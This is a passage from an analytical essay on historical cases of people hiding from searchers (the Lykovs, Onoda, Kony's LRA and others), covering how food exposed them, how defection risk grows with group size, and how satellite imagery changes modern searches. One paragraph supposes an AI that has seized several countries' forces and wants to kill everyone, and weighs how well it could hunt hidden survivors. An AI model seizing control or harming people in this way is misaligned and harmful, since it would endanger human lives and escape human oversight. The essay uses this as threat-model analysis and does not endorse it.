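| Phillips | Almost 4 years | 4 | Police, aircraft | Supplies from break-ins, probably helpers | A reported burglary |

Getting food exposed most of these people. The Lykovs and Nakamura grew their own and were seen from the air. Rudolph and Phillips went to places with shops and witnesses. Kony's group did both and has dealt regularly with traders who could report it. Growing too little was also dangerous. After a frost in June 1960 killed the Lykovs' crops, the family ate bark and leather, and the mother starved to death the following winter.

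Larger groups need more land or more outside help, and they contain more people who might leave. Suppose each member independently has a 2 percent chance each year of leaving and telling somebody where the others are. The chance that nobody does so in ten years is 82 percent for a group of one, 36 percent for a group of five and under 2 percent for a group of 20. Kony's group lost at least 51 people in 2024 and 2025, but many were captives, who had strong reasons to escape. Families and volunteers would probably stay together longer.

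A large group can also survive losses that would end a small one. The LRA remained a fighting force after hundreds of its members deserted, but Onoda was alone after losing three companions.

### Applying these cases to a modern search

Most of these searchers lacked frequent satellite images and software to analyze them. If the Lykovs' garden covered half a hectare, it would have filled less than one pixel in an image from the first Landsat satellite, launched in 1972. It would fill about 50 Sentinel-2 pixels today. Nakamura's much smaller plot would fill six. Software trained to find small clearings might still miss his plot, but it could check a new image every few days.

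A search for a group like Kony's could also cover far more ground now. Photographing 425,000 km² at 30-centimetre resolution would take about three hours of Vantor's current capacity, if there were no cloud or competing orders. Analysts have shown that such images can distinguish inhabited villages from abandoned ones in insurgent-held Borno. The images would be less useful for finding Onoda or Rudolph, who had no gardens and spent much of their time under trees.

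The Kony search is the best guide to present-day searches because it used drones, lidar and intercepted signals. But its failure can't be blamed on those instruments alone, because the searchers had few helicopters, could not operate freely in Sudan and had to avoid harming captives. American troops were also not allowed to fight except in self-defence. An AI that had taken control of several countries' forces and wanted to kill everyone would not face these legal and moral limits, though it might still be short of aircraft and fuel.

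The effect of losing civilian support is harder to judge. Malayan villagers fed the guerrillas, and armed groups warned Kony of approaching troops. Survivors of a global catastrophe might have no such help. But civilians also informed on guerrillas, bought Kony's ivory and reported Phillips's break-in. If almost everyone else were dead, fewer people could report a hidden group, and anyone who left it might have nobody to tell. Several of the concealments in the table would probably have lasted longer under those conditions. Abandoned shops and warehouses could also supply a small group for some time before it had to plant a garden.

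Like the rescues that reach the news, these cases are a biased sample, because most are famous for how long they lasted. The sample also leaves out people who were never found. If a family like the Lykovs had starved in 1961, before anyone saw their garden, nobody would have known they had been there.
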